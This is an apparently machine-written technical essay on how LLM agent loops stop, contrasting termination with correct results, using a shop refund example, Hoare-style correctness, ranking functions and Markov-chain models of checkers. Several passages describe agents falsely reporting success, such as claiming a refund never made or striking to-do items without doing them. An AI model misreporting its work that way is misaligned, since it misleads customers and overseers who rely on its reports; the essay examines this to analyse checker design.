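# Halting and correct halting in LLM agent loops: what a proof of termination guarantees

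## How agent loops stop, and what counts as stopping correctly

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model (LLM) to carry out a task in several steps. The program gives the model tools, which are functions that can search files, query a database or send an email. The usual design is an agent loop, which is code that calls the model, acts on its output, feeds the result back and repeats until a stopping rule applies. A terminal state is one in which the loop takes no further step. The loop halts when it reaches any terminal state, whatever the quality of the work.

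Nothing in the design of an agent loop ensures that it halts when its task is done. Halting is a property of the program, but whether the bug is gone or the customer has the money depends on something outside it.

### One pass through the loop

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop, saying that a $40 lamp arrived broken and asking for a refund. The shop's agent has tools for looking up orders, issuing refunds and sending messages. The loop first assembles the context, the text the model will read, from the shop's instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message. Then it calls the model.

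*λ_A* (Liu, 2026), a formal calculus for agent programs, divides each pass through the loop into seven phases. First, the model produces some text. The runtime (the ordinary code around the model) then extracts an action from that text, finds the matching tool, runs it, turns its return value into a readable observation, and writes a summary to memory. The seventh phase is the stopping test. If the action means "finish", the loop halts. Otherwise, the observation is added to the context and the next pass begins. In the lamp example, the first pass might look up the order and return "$40, paid by card, delivered Tuesday". The second pass calls the refund tool and returns a confirmation number. In the third, the model writes to the customer and finishes.

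The model performs only the first of the seven phases. The stopping test is conventional code, but that code very often checks text the model wrote.

Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, found this design in 42 of 70 open-source agent projects. A project counted if the model chose each action by reading the context, with no explicit schedule or plan in the code. The remaining projects used event handlers, state machines, explicit graphs or mixtures. The figure is rough. Wei calls the choice of projects subjective and says that reclassifying the twelve borderline cases could move a category by up to ten percentage points. The appendix also gives the number of loop projects as 41 but lists 50. Eight of those also appear under a second category, and excluding them leaves 42.

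### The stopping rules in use

How does the code decide that a pass was the last one? Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, put that question to the documentation of 17 widely used agent frameworks. Thirteen rely on a signal that the model generates, three on logic in the runtime, and for one the documentation gives no rule for normal completion. Together with some research designs, the rules in circulation are these:

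- The model stops calling tools. A reply that contains only text counts as the final answer. OpenAI's Agents SDK and Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK both work this way.
- The model calls a special "finish" tool, as in Hugging Face's smolagents.
- The runtime finds an agreed phrase in the model's reply. The CAMEL framework ends its loop on a fixed completion marker.
- A counter reaches a cap on turns or attempts. Defaults vary a lot: 5 in Semantic Kernel's concrete strategy, 20 in Vercel's AI SDK, 500 in the coding agent OpenHands.
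- The answer has stopped changing. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) measures how much an answer has changed and combines this with other signals, behind a final clause that ends the loop unconditionally.
- A checker passes the result. A checker is whatever decides that a result is good enough: a test suite, a script, a second model, a person. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, require one that the agent cannot edit and that never reads the agent's account of its own work.
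- A person stops the run, or fails to approve the next step in time.

Many frameworks combine two of these, typically a signal from the model with a cap behind it.

In 663 raw configuration files from GitHub, Liu found six ways of stopping a loop besides an explicit finish tool: a cap on iterations (86 files), a string match on the model's output, a limit on rounds of conversation between agents, completion logic inside the framework's own code, an end node in a workflow graph, and a setting that forbids the agent to delegate the task further. As Liu describes them, none of them checks the work. In the calculus, all six behave like the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, so the loop stops and returns whatever state it was in.

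Liu ran an automatic configuration checker over 835 valid files and found 88 with no finish tool or other visible stopping rule, and another 95 with a cap but no way to finish before reaching it. Code elsewhere in a project could supply what its configuration file lacks, but Liu estimates that fewer than 5% of the 88 warnings are false alarms.

The choice of rule also affects how much work gets done. Wang and colleagues ran eight deployed models through 12 scripted scenarios under different rules, and judged success from the state of the environment. When the loop handed control back after any reply without a tool call, 45.5% of runs stalled because the model had written a message at a point that called for an action. A version that waited for a written marker did worse, completing 13 percentage points fewer tasks, and 22.7% of its runs ended because the marker was missing. (That version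 also carried extra instructions, so the rule itself may not account for the whole gap.)

### Four endings for one refund

In the lamp example, suppose the shop wants exactly one refund of $40 on the order, paid to the card the customer used, and a message telling her so. This is the specification, which a correct result must satisfy. Suppose also that when the agent reports that it has finished, a script called a checker queries the refunds table, and the loop stops if the script passes.

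In the good ending, the agent issues the refund and reports it, the script finds the entry, and the loop halts.

In the next ending, the agent issues the refund and never stops. Perhaps the runtime is waiting for a marker that the model doesn't write, so it keeps prompting the model to continue, and the model keeps looking up the order. In *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) scanned 6,549 repositories and confirmed 68 loops in 47 projects that could repeat without any effective limit. These are paths through source code, so confirming them didn't require observing an endless run. One was in a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA. If the model returned neither a tool call nor usable text, the code added an instruction to give a real answer and tried again, with no cap on retries. Hou and colleagues don't count an exit as a limit if it depends on the model's output,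 which seems right, since the model may never produce that output. For the customer, the later turns are a greater danger than the computing bill, because the database could be exactly as the shop wants it after turn three and then be made wrong by a second refund on turn nine.

The third ending is the reverse, in which the agent reports a refund that the database does not contain. The model writes "I've refunded your $40" without having called the refund tool, or after a call that failed. Under the rule that a reply without tool calls is final, the loop halts at once. OpenHands records any such text-only reply under a status that its code defines as having completed the task, although it has a separate status for runs that get stuck. Wang and colleagues show a real example on τ²-bench, a public benchmark of customer-service tasks. The task required an internet speed of at least 200 Mbps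 and the measured speed was 27.5, but the model signalled that it was done, which ended the run. A false success is a report that a task is complete when the actual state shows that it is not. The shop's script would catch the false refund report because it reads the table. So would τ²-bench's scoring of retail tasks, which compares databases and does not use the agent's messages. A checker that read only the agent's closing message would probably miss it.

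In the last ending, the refund tool returns an error every time, and the loop halts at its cap of, say, five attempts without anyone having accepted a result. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish this case from others by giving a loop five possible outcomes: the checker passed the result, the budget ran out, an approval is outstanding, someone hit the kill switch, or the checker could not reach a verdict. Only the first is a claim that the result is good. An exhausted budget shows that the agent used its allotted attempts and none passed, but it doesn't show that the refund failed. The payment system may have processed the fifth request and then timed out before replying.

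| Ending | Halted? | Accepted by the checker? | Specification met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund made and reported | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Refund made, loop never stops | No | No | For now, apart perhaps from the message |
| Refund reported, absent from the database | Yes | Only by a checker that trusts the report | No |
| Attempts exhausted | Yes | No | Usually not, but possibly |

An accepted outcome is a terminal state that the loop reached because the checker passed the result. A correct halt is an accepted outcome whose result also satisfies the specification. Only the first row describes a correct halt.

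### Partial and total correctness

Computer scientists drew a closely related distinction in the 1960s, for ordinary programs. Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, attached a proposition to each arrow of a program's flowchart and showed how to prove, step by step, that each proposition holds whenever the program passes along its arrow. If the program reaches its exit, the proposition at the exit is true, and that proposition can describe the right answer. Floyd then pointed out that none of this shows the program will ever reach an exit. That takes a separate proof, in which some quantity falls at every step and cannot fall for ever. (An attempt counter is such a quantity, which is why termination proofs for agent loops are available at all.)

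Two years later Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, put the idea into a notation still in use. P{Q}R means that if the statement P is true before program Q starts, then R will be true when Q completes. Hoare added the same warning, that this holds "provided that the program successfully terminates". Manna and Pnueli, in their 1973 report *Axiomatic Approach to Total Correctness of Programs*, state both standards. A program is partially correct if its result is right whenever it halts, and totally correct if it also does halt.

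Hoare's own example shows how little partial correctness can guarantee. The program divides x by y by repeatedly subtracting y from x until the remainder is smaller than y, and counting the subtractions. Hoare proves that if the program finishes, the quotient and remainder are correct, with no condition on y. If y is zero, subtracting it never shrinks the remainder, so the program runs forever. The theorem is still true, because it only describes what holds on completion. The second ending of the refund story is a similar case.

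The opposite failure takes three lines:

```
read amount_paid
refund := 0
return refund
```

It is easy to prove that this program halts on every input, and to give the exact number of steps. But if the specification says that the refund must equal the amount paid, the program is wrong for every customer who paid anything. The termination proof doesn't rule out this error, because the same proof would work if the second line were `refund := amount_paid`.

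The most useful piece of Hoare's system for agent loops is probably the rule for repetition. A loop of the form "while B, do S" ends only when B is false, so on exit you know that B is false and that anything true at the start and preserved by every pass is still true. If an agent loop runs while the model keeps calling tools, you know on exit that the last reply contained no tool call. If the loop also has a cap, you know that either the last reply contained no tool call or the counter ran out. If the loop runs until a checker passes the result, you know that the checker passed it. Knowing any of these things is not the same as knowing that the customer has her $40.

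Passing the checker shows that an output is correct only if every output that passes satisfies the specification. Hoare's rules allow us to infer anything that a proved result logically implies, but the implication from passing to satisfying the specification must be shown separately. It is a claim about the checker, and reasoning about when the loop stops cannot establish it.

The other half of the rule, about what every pass preserves, can help too. If the refund tool rejects a second refund on the same order, then "at most one refund" holds after any number of turns, whatever the model writes. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for the model call. Liu's calculus treats the model as an oracle, a black box that returns some string, and assumes nothing about its content.

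### Correct according to what?

Correctness is therefore relative to a specification, which someone has to write. Hoare thought the most important thing about a program was whether it did what its user wanted, but proof methods apply only if someone can state those wishes rigorously. A refund is harder to specify than it sounds. Suppose the shop's script checks for a $40 entry against the order. The entry may be there even though the money went to a card the customer has since cancelled, or she may also have expected back the $6 she paid for delivery. In either case, the loop halts and the script passes, so the result meets the specification, but the customer doesn't have what she asked for.

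When Wang and colleagues first scored the telecom tasks in τ²-bench, their rule for "completed" checked only the state of the environment. On 20 of the tasks, the agent was supposed to hand the customer over to a human. The rule didn't include that requirement, so it counted those tasks as complete from the first turn, before any handover. They replaced the rule after an audit found the mistake.

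## Proofs that a loop halts

Finding a falling quantity of the kind Floyd described, such as the number of attempts left, is enough to prove that a loop halts. The proof needs no specification and almost no assumptions about what the model writes.

### Quantities that run out

Computer scientists call such a quantity a ranking function. It assigns each program state a value from a well-founded order, one in which values can't keep decreasing forever. The natural numbers are well-founded, since from 10 you can go down at most ten times. The positive fractions aren't, because you can go from 1 to 1/2 to 1/4 and so on without end. A ranking function and a proof that every pass through the loop lowers it together form a termination certificate, which anyone can check without running the program.

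One number isn't always enough. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, give this loop over whole numbers:

```
while x > 0:
    x := x - y
    y := y + 1
```

When the loop starts at x = 5 and y = −3, x rises to 8, 10 and 11 before it falls, ending at −4 on the ninth pass. Li and colleagues show that no formula of the form ax + by + c works as a ranking function for this loop. A lexicographic ranking function does work. It uses a pair of numbers compared in dictionary order, so the second number matters only when the first numbers tie. The first number is 1 − y while y is zero or less and 0 after that, and the second is x. On every pass, either the first number falls (and x may rise by any amount), or the first number stays at 0 and x falls. The first number can fall only finitely many times, and after that x can too, so the loop halts.

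*Lexicographic Ranking Supermartingales* (Agrawal, Chatterjee and Novotný, 2017) describes ranking functions as sound and complete for programs that make no random choices. This means that such a program always halts if and only if it has a ranking function, though someone still has to find that function.

### When progress depends on chance

A language model normally samples its output, so the same situation may lead to progress on one run and none on another. Requiring a quantity to fall at every step is therefore too strict, but it may be enough for the quantity to fall on average.

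A ranking supermartingale is a quantity V that is never negative and that is expected to fall by at least some fixed amount c > 0 at each step while the loop is running, whatever has happened so far. The expected number of steps before halting is then at most V(start)/c. Kenyon-Roberts and Ong (2021) state this as a lemma in *Supermartingales, Ranking Functions and Probabilistic Lambda Calculus*. According to *Positive Almost-Sure Termination* (2023), Bournez and Garnier were the first to use ranking supermartingales to prove that a random program's expected running time is finite, in 2005. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan (2013) applied them to programs with infinitely many possible states in *Probabilistic Program Analysis with Martingales*.

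The proof is short. Write T for the number of steps the loop takes and V₀, V₁, V₂ and so on for the value after each step, with V staying put once the loop has halted. The loop is still running after n steps with probability P(T > n), and only then does the next step lower V. So

E[Vₙ₊₁] ≤ E[Vₙ] − c · P(T > n).

Add these inequalities up over the first N steps. Since V is never negative,

0 ≤ E[V_N] ≤ V₀ − c · (P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > N − 1)).

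The sum in brackets is therefore at most V₀/c, however large N is. As N grows, the sum approaches the expected value of T, because a run of seven steps, for example, contributes to exactly seven of its terms. The expected value of T is therefore also at most V₀/c, and because it is finite, the probability of running forever is zero. Intuitively, the loop can't run forever because V starts at V₀, falls by at least c per step on average, and can't go below zero.

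An agent starts with ten open items on its to-do list and loops until the list is empty. If the number of open items falls by at least 0.5 per round on average, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds, the expected number of rounds is at most 10/0.5 = 20. The probability that a run lasts 200 rounds or more is then at most 20/200, or one in ten.

Suppose instead that the agent strikes items off without doing them. The number of open items falls as before, so the proof and its bound of 20 still hold. An agent that strikes off all ten items at once also satisfies the assumption and halts after one round.

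The argument could use a better target than an empty list, namely the states in which all ten jobs are done. *Stochastic Invariants for Probabilistic Termination* (2016) allows this because it defines ranking supermartingales for reaching any chosen set of states. V would then have to count the jobs not yet done, whatever the list shows. The algebra would be the same, but the proof would depend on the model lowering that number on average, which is a much harder assumption to defend.

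Even the weaker assumption is demanding, because it must hold after every possible history. Suppose an agent closes one item per round on half of its tasks and never closes any on the other half. Averaged over all tasks, the list shrinks by 0.5 in the first round, but half the runs never end, so the expected number of rounds is infinite. An average rate of progress measured across a benchmark therefore cannot be used as the c in the theorem.

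The fixed c matters too. Imagine an agent that starts with one item and, in each round, either closes an item or discovers a new one, with equal probability. The expected length of the list never changes while the loop runs. This is a random walk that stops at zero. It halts with probability 1, but its expected running time is infinite, and Majumdar and Sathiyanarayana (2024) use it in *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* to distinguish halting with probability 1 from halting in finite expected time. No ranking supermartingale exists for the walk. Their proof rule can handle such programs. It requires one quantity that never rises on average and a second that certifies that every reachable state has some finite path to the end.

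Stronger conditions give more than an average. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) describes earlier work showing that, if V also can't change by more than a fixed amount in one step, the probability of a very long run shrinks exponentially with its length. Whether any deployed agent meets these conditions depends on the model and can't be settled by mathematics alone.

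### Why a cap is enough

A cap on rounds is enough to prove that a loop halts, because the number of rounds left falls every round. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, Sahil Shrivastava studies a loop in which one model drafts an answer, a second model criticises it, and the first revises. The loop may stop because the critic approves, because successive drafts hardly differ in meaning, or because a quality score has stopped rising. If none of these stops it first, it stops at a maximum number of rounds. Shrivastava proves (Theorem 1) that the loop halts within this maximum for any input and any sequence of drafts, even drafts chosen by an adversary.

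The proof takes only a few lines because the counter goes up by one each round and no setting can switch off the final clause. The theorem would still hold without the three content-based rules, even though they were meant to improve on the counter and are the only part of the system of research interest.

Even here the order of the code matters. In the simplified version that Shrivastava prints, a clause that always continues after the first draft comes before the cap. With a cap of one, that function would allow a second round. (The surrounding program counts rounds separately and would stop anyway.)

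An earlier version of the project made the much stronger claim that each round of revision is a contraction, a mapping that brings any two points closer together by at least a fixed proportion, so that repeating it leads to a single fixed point. Shrivastava withdrew the claim because nobody has proved this for language models, and because the same call can return different text. Even if the theorem had held, it wouldn't have shown correctness, since drafts can settle on a wrong answer.

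Liu proves the corresponding result for agents in general: an agent capped at n steps halts within n iterations, whether or not it ever calls its finish tool. The cap also limits cost. At 20 steps and one cent per call, a run costs at most 20 cents. The one cent must be the maximum price of any call, and later calls often cost more because the context has grown.

Liu's proof also assumes that each pass re-enters the loop at most once. If every pass could launch two more copies of the loop, each with one step fewer, a cap of 20 would permit 2²⁰ − 1 passes, or about a million. This assumption matters when agents can start other agents.

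Both proofs count rounds, so both need every round to finish. Liu explicitly assumes that every call to the model or a tool returns, while Shrivastava leaves this assumption unstated. A model call isn't guaranteed to return. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that generating a single reply is already a loop, in which the model produces one token (a word or piece of a word) after another until it produces an end marker. Deployed systems impose a fixed limit on that loop too. Tool calls also need a limit, since a command that waits for keyboard input may never return.

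### Plans with timeouts

Wei includes the time limits in the theorem. In the proposed design, Graph Harness, a planner first writes the whole task as a set of steps, with arrows showing which steps depend on which. The plan is finite, has no cycles, and cannot be changed during execution. Each step has a timeout and a retry limit. A step that waits for a person also has a time limit, after which the system cancels it. Each step ends as executed, failed, cancelled or skipped, and then stays in that state.

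Under these conditions (Theorem 6.2), every step reaches a terminal state within a bounded time. The bound is the sum of each step's timeout multiplied by one more than its number of retries, plus the limits on waiting for people. Suppose the lamp refund has three steps (looking up the order, issuing the refund and writing to the customer), each with a 60-second timeout and two retries. The bound is 3 × 60 × 3 = 540 seconds, or nine minutes. If a manager must approve the refund and has a day to do it, the bound increases by a day.

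The published proof is a sketch, and its count of state changes is too low. It counts one visit per step to each non-terminal state, but a step that fails and retries repeats those states. Multiplying by the number of attempts would fix this. A second gap is that the plan's rules return an approved step to the queue, so the software must record the approval. Otherwise the step could have to wait for approval again, and the bound counts only one wait per step. Neither problem looks serious, but Wei's design has no implementation that might have revealed them.

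The theorem also covers only one version of a plan. If retries and local patches don't work, Graph Harness can ask the planner for a new version, and Theorem 6.2 by itself puts no limit on how often that happens. Nor does it need any step to succeed: a plan in which every step fails satisfies it perfectly well. (Wei has a separate theorem about correct outputs, which takes the reliability of each step's validation as given.)

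### Reopening finished steps

Wei's proof relies on finished steps staying finished, but in real work they often need to be reopened. For example, code written for a database can't pass its tests if the database design, finished in an earlier step, was wrong. Bhardwaj and colleagues allow finished steps to be reopened and prove that the whole process still halts.

Each step in their system is a loop with its own cap on attempts. A loop may also have a no-progress window, which ends it after a set number of consecutive attempts without a change that the checker can detect. When a step uses up its attempts, it may trigger a repair, which reopens an earlier step and everything downstream of it and restores their attempts. This breaks the simple counting argument, because the number of attempts left can go up.

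The solution is a lexicographic measure. Its first number is the repair rounds left in the run, and its second is the total attempts left in the current round. Suppose three steps have caps of 5, 3 and 2, and the run allows two repair rounds. The measure starts at (2, 10). Each attempt lowers the second number, so the first attempt gives (2, 9). A repair may raise the second number back to 10, but it lowers the first, giving at worst (1, 10), which comes before (2, 0) in dictionary order. The measure therefore falls with every attempt and every repair, and only finitely many other operations can occur between them.

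Theorem 5.2 bounds the total number of attempts by (R + 1) times the sum of the caps, where R is the number of repair rounds allowed. In the example, that is 3 × 10 = 30. Anyone can compute the bound from the configuration file before the run starts. It is deliberately loose because it counts every step at its full cap in every round, even though a repair reopens only part of the graph.

The theorem assumes that every call to a worker or checker returns, and that no step is waiting for a person's approval. A run can therefore wait indefinitely for approval without contradicting the theorem. Bhardwaj and colleagues' engine limits how long a worker may run, but it never interrupts a checker, because an interrupted check yields no verdict. A test suite that hangs would presumably hang the loop.

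The other essential assumption is that one repair budget covers the whole run and is never reset. To see why the repair budget isn't set per step, as the cap on attempts is, suppose steps P and Q may each trigger one repair, and reopening a step restores all of its budgets.

| Event | Repairs left for P | Repairs left for Q |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| P fails and reopens Q | 0 | 1 |
| Q fails and reopens P | 1 | 0 |
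| P fails and reopens Q | 0 | 1 |

The last row repeats the second, so the cycle can go on forever without either step exceeding its budget. No ranking function can prove that this cycle halts, because a quantity that falls at every step cannot return to an earlier value.

Refilling the counters breaks the proof, although Bhardwaj and colleagues blame the use of a separate counter for each step. If each step had a fixed number of repairs for the whole run, the total would be finite and the proof would work with that total in place of R. A single shared counter is only the easiest way to prevent refills. The formal definition in *Bounded Loops* lets a step reopen only steps that it depends on, so P and Q could not reopen each other. A refill would still break the proof, because when a failed step reopens an earlier one, everything downstream starts afresh, including the failed step, which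 would get back the repair it had just used.

A crash can accidentally refill the repair budget if the program keeps its count of repairs in memory, because the count goes back to zero on restart. The engine therefore counts repairs from its saved log. When Bhardwaj and colleagues removed that safeguard to see whether their tests would catch the problem, the test never finished, so it didn't report a failure.

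### Do the bounds hold when the code runs?

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested two of their bounds on a loop meant to fill in missing checksums in a set of records. The worker was a deterministic script that repaired a fixed number of records per attempt, so they could predict exactly when the loop should stop.

In the first test, the worker fixed one record per attempt, under a cap of 10 attempts. With between 1 and 10 faulty records, the loop should take one attempt per faulty record. With 12 or 16, it should stop after 10 attempts with some records still faulty. All nine predictions were exact.

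The second test was of the no-progress window, set to three attempts. The worker did useful work for 0, 1, 2 or 4 attempts and then stalled, and the loop stopped after 3, 4, 5 and 7 attempts respectively, again exactly as predicted. This saved between three and seven attempts compared with running to the cap. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured a median of 48.3 seconds per turn with a real model provider, and at that rate seven attempts would take nearly six minutes.

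These results show that the controller counts correctly. Bhardwaj and colleagues are clear that the results don't measure how well any agent works. Neither test involved a repair, so only the proof supports the factor of (R + 1).

It is still worth testing that the software counts correctly, because a proof about a procedure applies only to software that follows the procedure. At one stage the no-progress rule could not fire for any worker running as a separate process, because the code compared the files with a snapshot that was never updated. In all, Bhardwaj and colleagues found six cases in which their system declared a bound but never enforced it.

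The most instructive failure occurred without breaking the bound. One loop used up its whole budget on every run and halted exactly as the theorem requires, but the agent never ran. The surrounding software withheld an environment variable that the agent program needed to load its configuration, so the program exited at once with empty output all four times. The log recorded this as an agent that had received four chances and failed. Theorem 5.1, the single-loop version of the result, still applies because it covers any worker, including one that does nothing.

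### What no procedure can decide

Turing showed that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts. An agent loop with no cap can run arbitrary code through its tools, so no general test exists for such loops either. A loop with an enforced cap and a time limit on every call always halts, so it doesn't need a test.

Correctness does not become trivial along with it. Take any program M, and build this refund calculator around it, with amounts in cents:

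```
read amount_paid
run M for amount_paid steps
if M has halted: return 0
otherwise: return amount_paid
```

The calculator halts on every input because it runs M for only a limited number of steps. The specification requires the refund to equal the amount paid. If M never halts, every refund is right. If M halts after 5,000 steps, everyone who paid less than $50 gets the right refund and everyone else gets nothing. So the calculator is correct on all inputs exactly when M never halts. No procedure can decide, for every always-halting program, whether it meets this specification on all inputs, because that procedure would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

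Trying one amount after another will eventually expose a faulty calculator, but if the calculator is right and the amount has no upper limit, the testing never ends. If the shop sells nothing above $10,000, there are about a million possible inputs and you can try them all. Trying every input is impractical even for short text. A message of 125 characters, at eight bits each, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, a number with 302 digits.

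Undecidability rules out a method that works for every program, but it is still possible to prove things about particular programs, including that they halt. Li and colleagues had a language model propose ranking functions for 358 C programs, all of which do halt, and used conventional verification software to check each proposal. They obtained verified ranking functions for 333 of the programs, and for 346 when they combined the system with another tool. A proposal counted only if the verifier accepted it, so the model did not have to be reliable.

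To check a single finished run, we only need to know whether this customer's refund is right, not what the agent would do for every possible customer. If the specification is decidable, meaning that some procedure always settles whether a given result satisfies it, then that procedure can check the run. A query to the refunds table is one example. But some specifications have no such procedure. If a coding agent delivers a program, and the specification requires that program to halt on every input, then checking the run means solving a halting problem, even though the agent itself has already stopped.

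### Machines that halt

Melo and colleagues propose designing AI systems so that they always halt, meaning that they reach a terminal state in a finite number of steps. They represent human values by a judge, a function that reads a system's input and output and returns true or false. By Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial property of what programs compute, no procedure can decide for an arbitrary AI system whether its outputs will always satisfy the judge. They conclude that developers should build systems from parts and operations that already have proofs, with halting as one of the built-in properties, instead of trying to certify arbitrary systems.

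They suggest several ways of doing this. A global counter can end the run, or a parameter inside the model can force its output to a fixed final value after a certain number of iterations. They also suggest a utility function in which the penalty for running past the allotted time exceeds any reward the system could earn. The penalty seems much weaker than the other methods. A counter in the surrounding code stops the loop whatever the model does, whereas a penalty works only if training has made the model respond to it.

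The proposal is right that if a system never produces a final output, the judge may never have anything to evaluate. For a system that does halt, Melo and colleagues describe a filter that runs the judge on the output and, if the judge rejects it, returns a harmless output that the judge is known to accept. For the shop, this substitute might be a message handing the case to a human. The combined system always satisfies the judge, but this guarantee is only as good as the judge, and Melo and colleagues name defining the judge as the main practical difficulty. They also accept that the substitute may make the system less accurate.

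Melo and colleagues go too far when they claim that guaranteed halting also makes other properties, including alignment, decidable. They support this with a network whose input has a fixed length, so one can in principle try every input. The claim is false for inputs of unlimited length. The refund calculator, for example, always halts, but its correctness is still undecidable in general. Melo and colleagues do say explicitly that halting doesn't make a system aligned.

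The filter also works best for a system that only returns an answer. An agent acts while it runs, so it may have sent an email or issued a refund twice before the judge checks the final output, and replacing that output won't undo either action. A cap improves safety by limiting how many such actions the agent can take. To prevent a bad action, though, the judge would have to approve each action before the tool runs, and its specification would have to cover actions as well as answers.

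## Expected time to halt and expected time to a correct result

A termination proof can hold whatever the model writes, because it depends only on a counter. It doesn't establish how long a typical run lasts or how often the work is right when the loop stops. To calculate those, we need probabilities for how the model and the checker behave. We can then use an absorbing Markov chain, a standard tool, to get both from the same few numbers. A change that improves one can make the other much worse.

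### A retry loop with three endings

Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug. On each attempt it starts from a fresh copy of the code and writes a fix, and then a test suite runs. If the tests pass, the loop halts. If they fail, the agent tries again, up to a cap of three attempts. Take these invented probabilities:

- p = 0.3 is the single-attempt success rate, the probability that an attempt produces a correct fix.
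- β = 0.9 is the true-accept rate, the probability that the tests pass a correct fix. (It is below 1 because, say, one test sometimes times out.)
- α = 0.1 is the false-accept rate, the probability that the tests pass a wrong fix.

We assume for now that attempts are independent, so a failed attempt doesn't change the next one's chances. Each attempt has a 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 chance of producing a correct fix that passes, and a 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 chance of producing a wrong fix that passes. The remaining 0.66 is the chance that the tests reject the fix, rightly or wrongly.

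A Markov chain moves between states at random, and the probabilities of each next move depend only on the current state. An absorbing state is one that the chain never leaves once it enters. Here the states are attempts 1, 2 and 3, plus three absorbing states: correct acceptance, wrong acceptance and exhaustion. The matrix Q holds the probabilities of moving from one attempt to another, and the matrix R holds the probabilities of moving from an attempt to an absorbing state.

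```
         Q: to attempt           R: to ending
          1     2     3          correct  wrong  exhausted
from 1    0    0.66   0           0.27    0.07     0
from 2    0     0    0.66         0.27    0.07     0
from 3    0     0     0           0.27    0.07    0.66
```

Multiplying Q by itself n times gives the probability of being at each attempt after n moves. If we add these probabilities up over all n, we get the expected number of visits to each attempt:

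N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. The last step is the matrix version of 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x). *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits chains of this kind to records of agents' runs, credits N, the fundamental matrix, to Kemeny and Snell. For the bug-fixing loop its first row is (1, 0.66, 0.4356). The agent always makes a first attempt, makes a second with probability 0.66, and makes a third with probability 0.66². The row adds up to 2.10, which is the expected number of attempts before the loop halts.

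The product NR gives the probability of each ending. Its first row is (0.566, 0.147, 0.287), so 56.6% of runs end with an accepted correct fix, 14.7% end with a wrong fix that passed the tests, and 28.7% use up their attempts.

### Formulas for independent attempts

A loop this simple doesn't really need matrices. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives the same quantities directly for any unreliable problem-solver whose answers go through a checker. The probability that an attempt passes, whether or not it deserves to, is

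q = pβ + (1 − p)α = 0.34.

Attempt k + 1 takes place only if the checker rejected the first k, which has probability (1 − q)ᵏ. With a cap of T attempts, the expected number of rounds is therefore

1 + (1 − q) + … + (1 − q)ᵀ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − q)ᵀ)/q.

For T = 3 this is 2.10 again. Without a cap it is 1/q, or 2.94. (A ranking supermartingale gives the same figure: let V be 1 while the loop is running and 0 afterwards, so that it falls by 0.34 per round on average.)

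By Bayes' rule, correctness given acceptance, the probability that a result is correct once the checker has passed it, is

r = pβ/q = 0.27/0.34 = 79%.

Aksu prefers to write this in odds. Before the check, the odds that a fix is correct are 3 to 7. A pass multiplies them by β/α, which is 9 here, so they become 27 to 7. This form makes it easy to see that a checker is useless if β and α are equal, because the odds stay at 3 to 7 however many attempts the agent makes. Such a checker can still halt the loop, and if it passes everything, it does so after one round.

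When p, β and α are hard to measure separately, two probabilities are enough. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows this using the probability a that an attempt is correct and passes, and the probability b that it is wrong and passes. The expected number of attempts is 1/(a + b), and the share of accepted results that are wrong is b/(a + b). The attempts have to be independent, but checks within the checker can depend on one another in any way.

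### How long until a correct result?

The expected time until the bug-fixing loop halts correctly is infinite. Even without a cap, 21% of runs end in a wrong acceptance, and a bigger budget can't help them because they have already stopped. Their time to a correct halt is infinite, and an average that includes infinite values is infinite however rare they are. The same holds for any loop whose probability of a correct halt is below one.

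There are finite figures, but they measure different things. One is the average time among runs that end correctly, which is 2.94 rounds without a cap and 1.73 with a cap of three. Runs that end in a wrong acceptance take the same average time, because when attempts are independent, the round in which a fix passes doesn't indicate whether it is correct. The average for correct runs can also make a loop look better than it is. With a cap of one attempt, it is one round, even though 73% of runs don't end in a correct halt.

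Another figure is the cost per correct result if someone restarts the loop after every wrong or exhausted run. Each run takes (1 − (1 − q)ᵀ)/q rounds on average and ends correctly with probability r(1 − (1 − q)ᵀ). Dividing the first by the second cancels the term that contains the cap and leaves

1/(qr) = 1/(pβ) = 1/0.27 = 3.70 rounds.

This assumes that somebody outside the loop knows which accepted results are wrong. Users might find out when the bug comes back. If a program could easily detect wrong results, you would presumably use it as the checker.

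Now weaken the test suite so that it passes half of all wrong fixes.

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected rounds to halt, no cap | 2.94 | 1.61 |
| Correctness given acceptance | 79% | 44% |
| Wrong acceptances per correct one | 0.26 | 1.30 |
| Rounds per correct result, with restarts | 3.70 | 3.70 |

The loop now halts almost twice as fast, but more than half of the fixes it delivers are wrong. If we measured only the average time to completion, this would look like progress. The last row doesn't change because α does not appear in 1/(pβ). Weaker tests don't make the agent better at fixing bugs, so a correct fix takes as many rounds as before, but people have five times as many wrong fixes to find and throw out.

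### The 4/δ bound

*The 4/δ Bound* (Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses an absorbing chain to model systems in which a language model writes code and formal verification software checks it. The pipeline has four stages: generating the code, compiling it, finding loop invariants (statements that stay true on every pass through a loop), and running a solver to attempt the final proof. At each stage, the model either succeeds with probability δ and moves on, or fails and tries again. After the fourth stage succeeds, the chain enters its only absorbing state, called Verified.

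Each stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so the whole pipeline takes 4/δ. At δ = 0.5 that is eight attempts. It also follows that the pipeline reaches Verified with probability 1 for any δ above zero. (One passage gives the exact expectation as 4/δ − 3, which can't be right. At δ = 1 it would mean getting through four stages in one step.)

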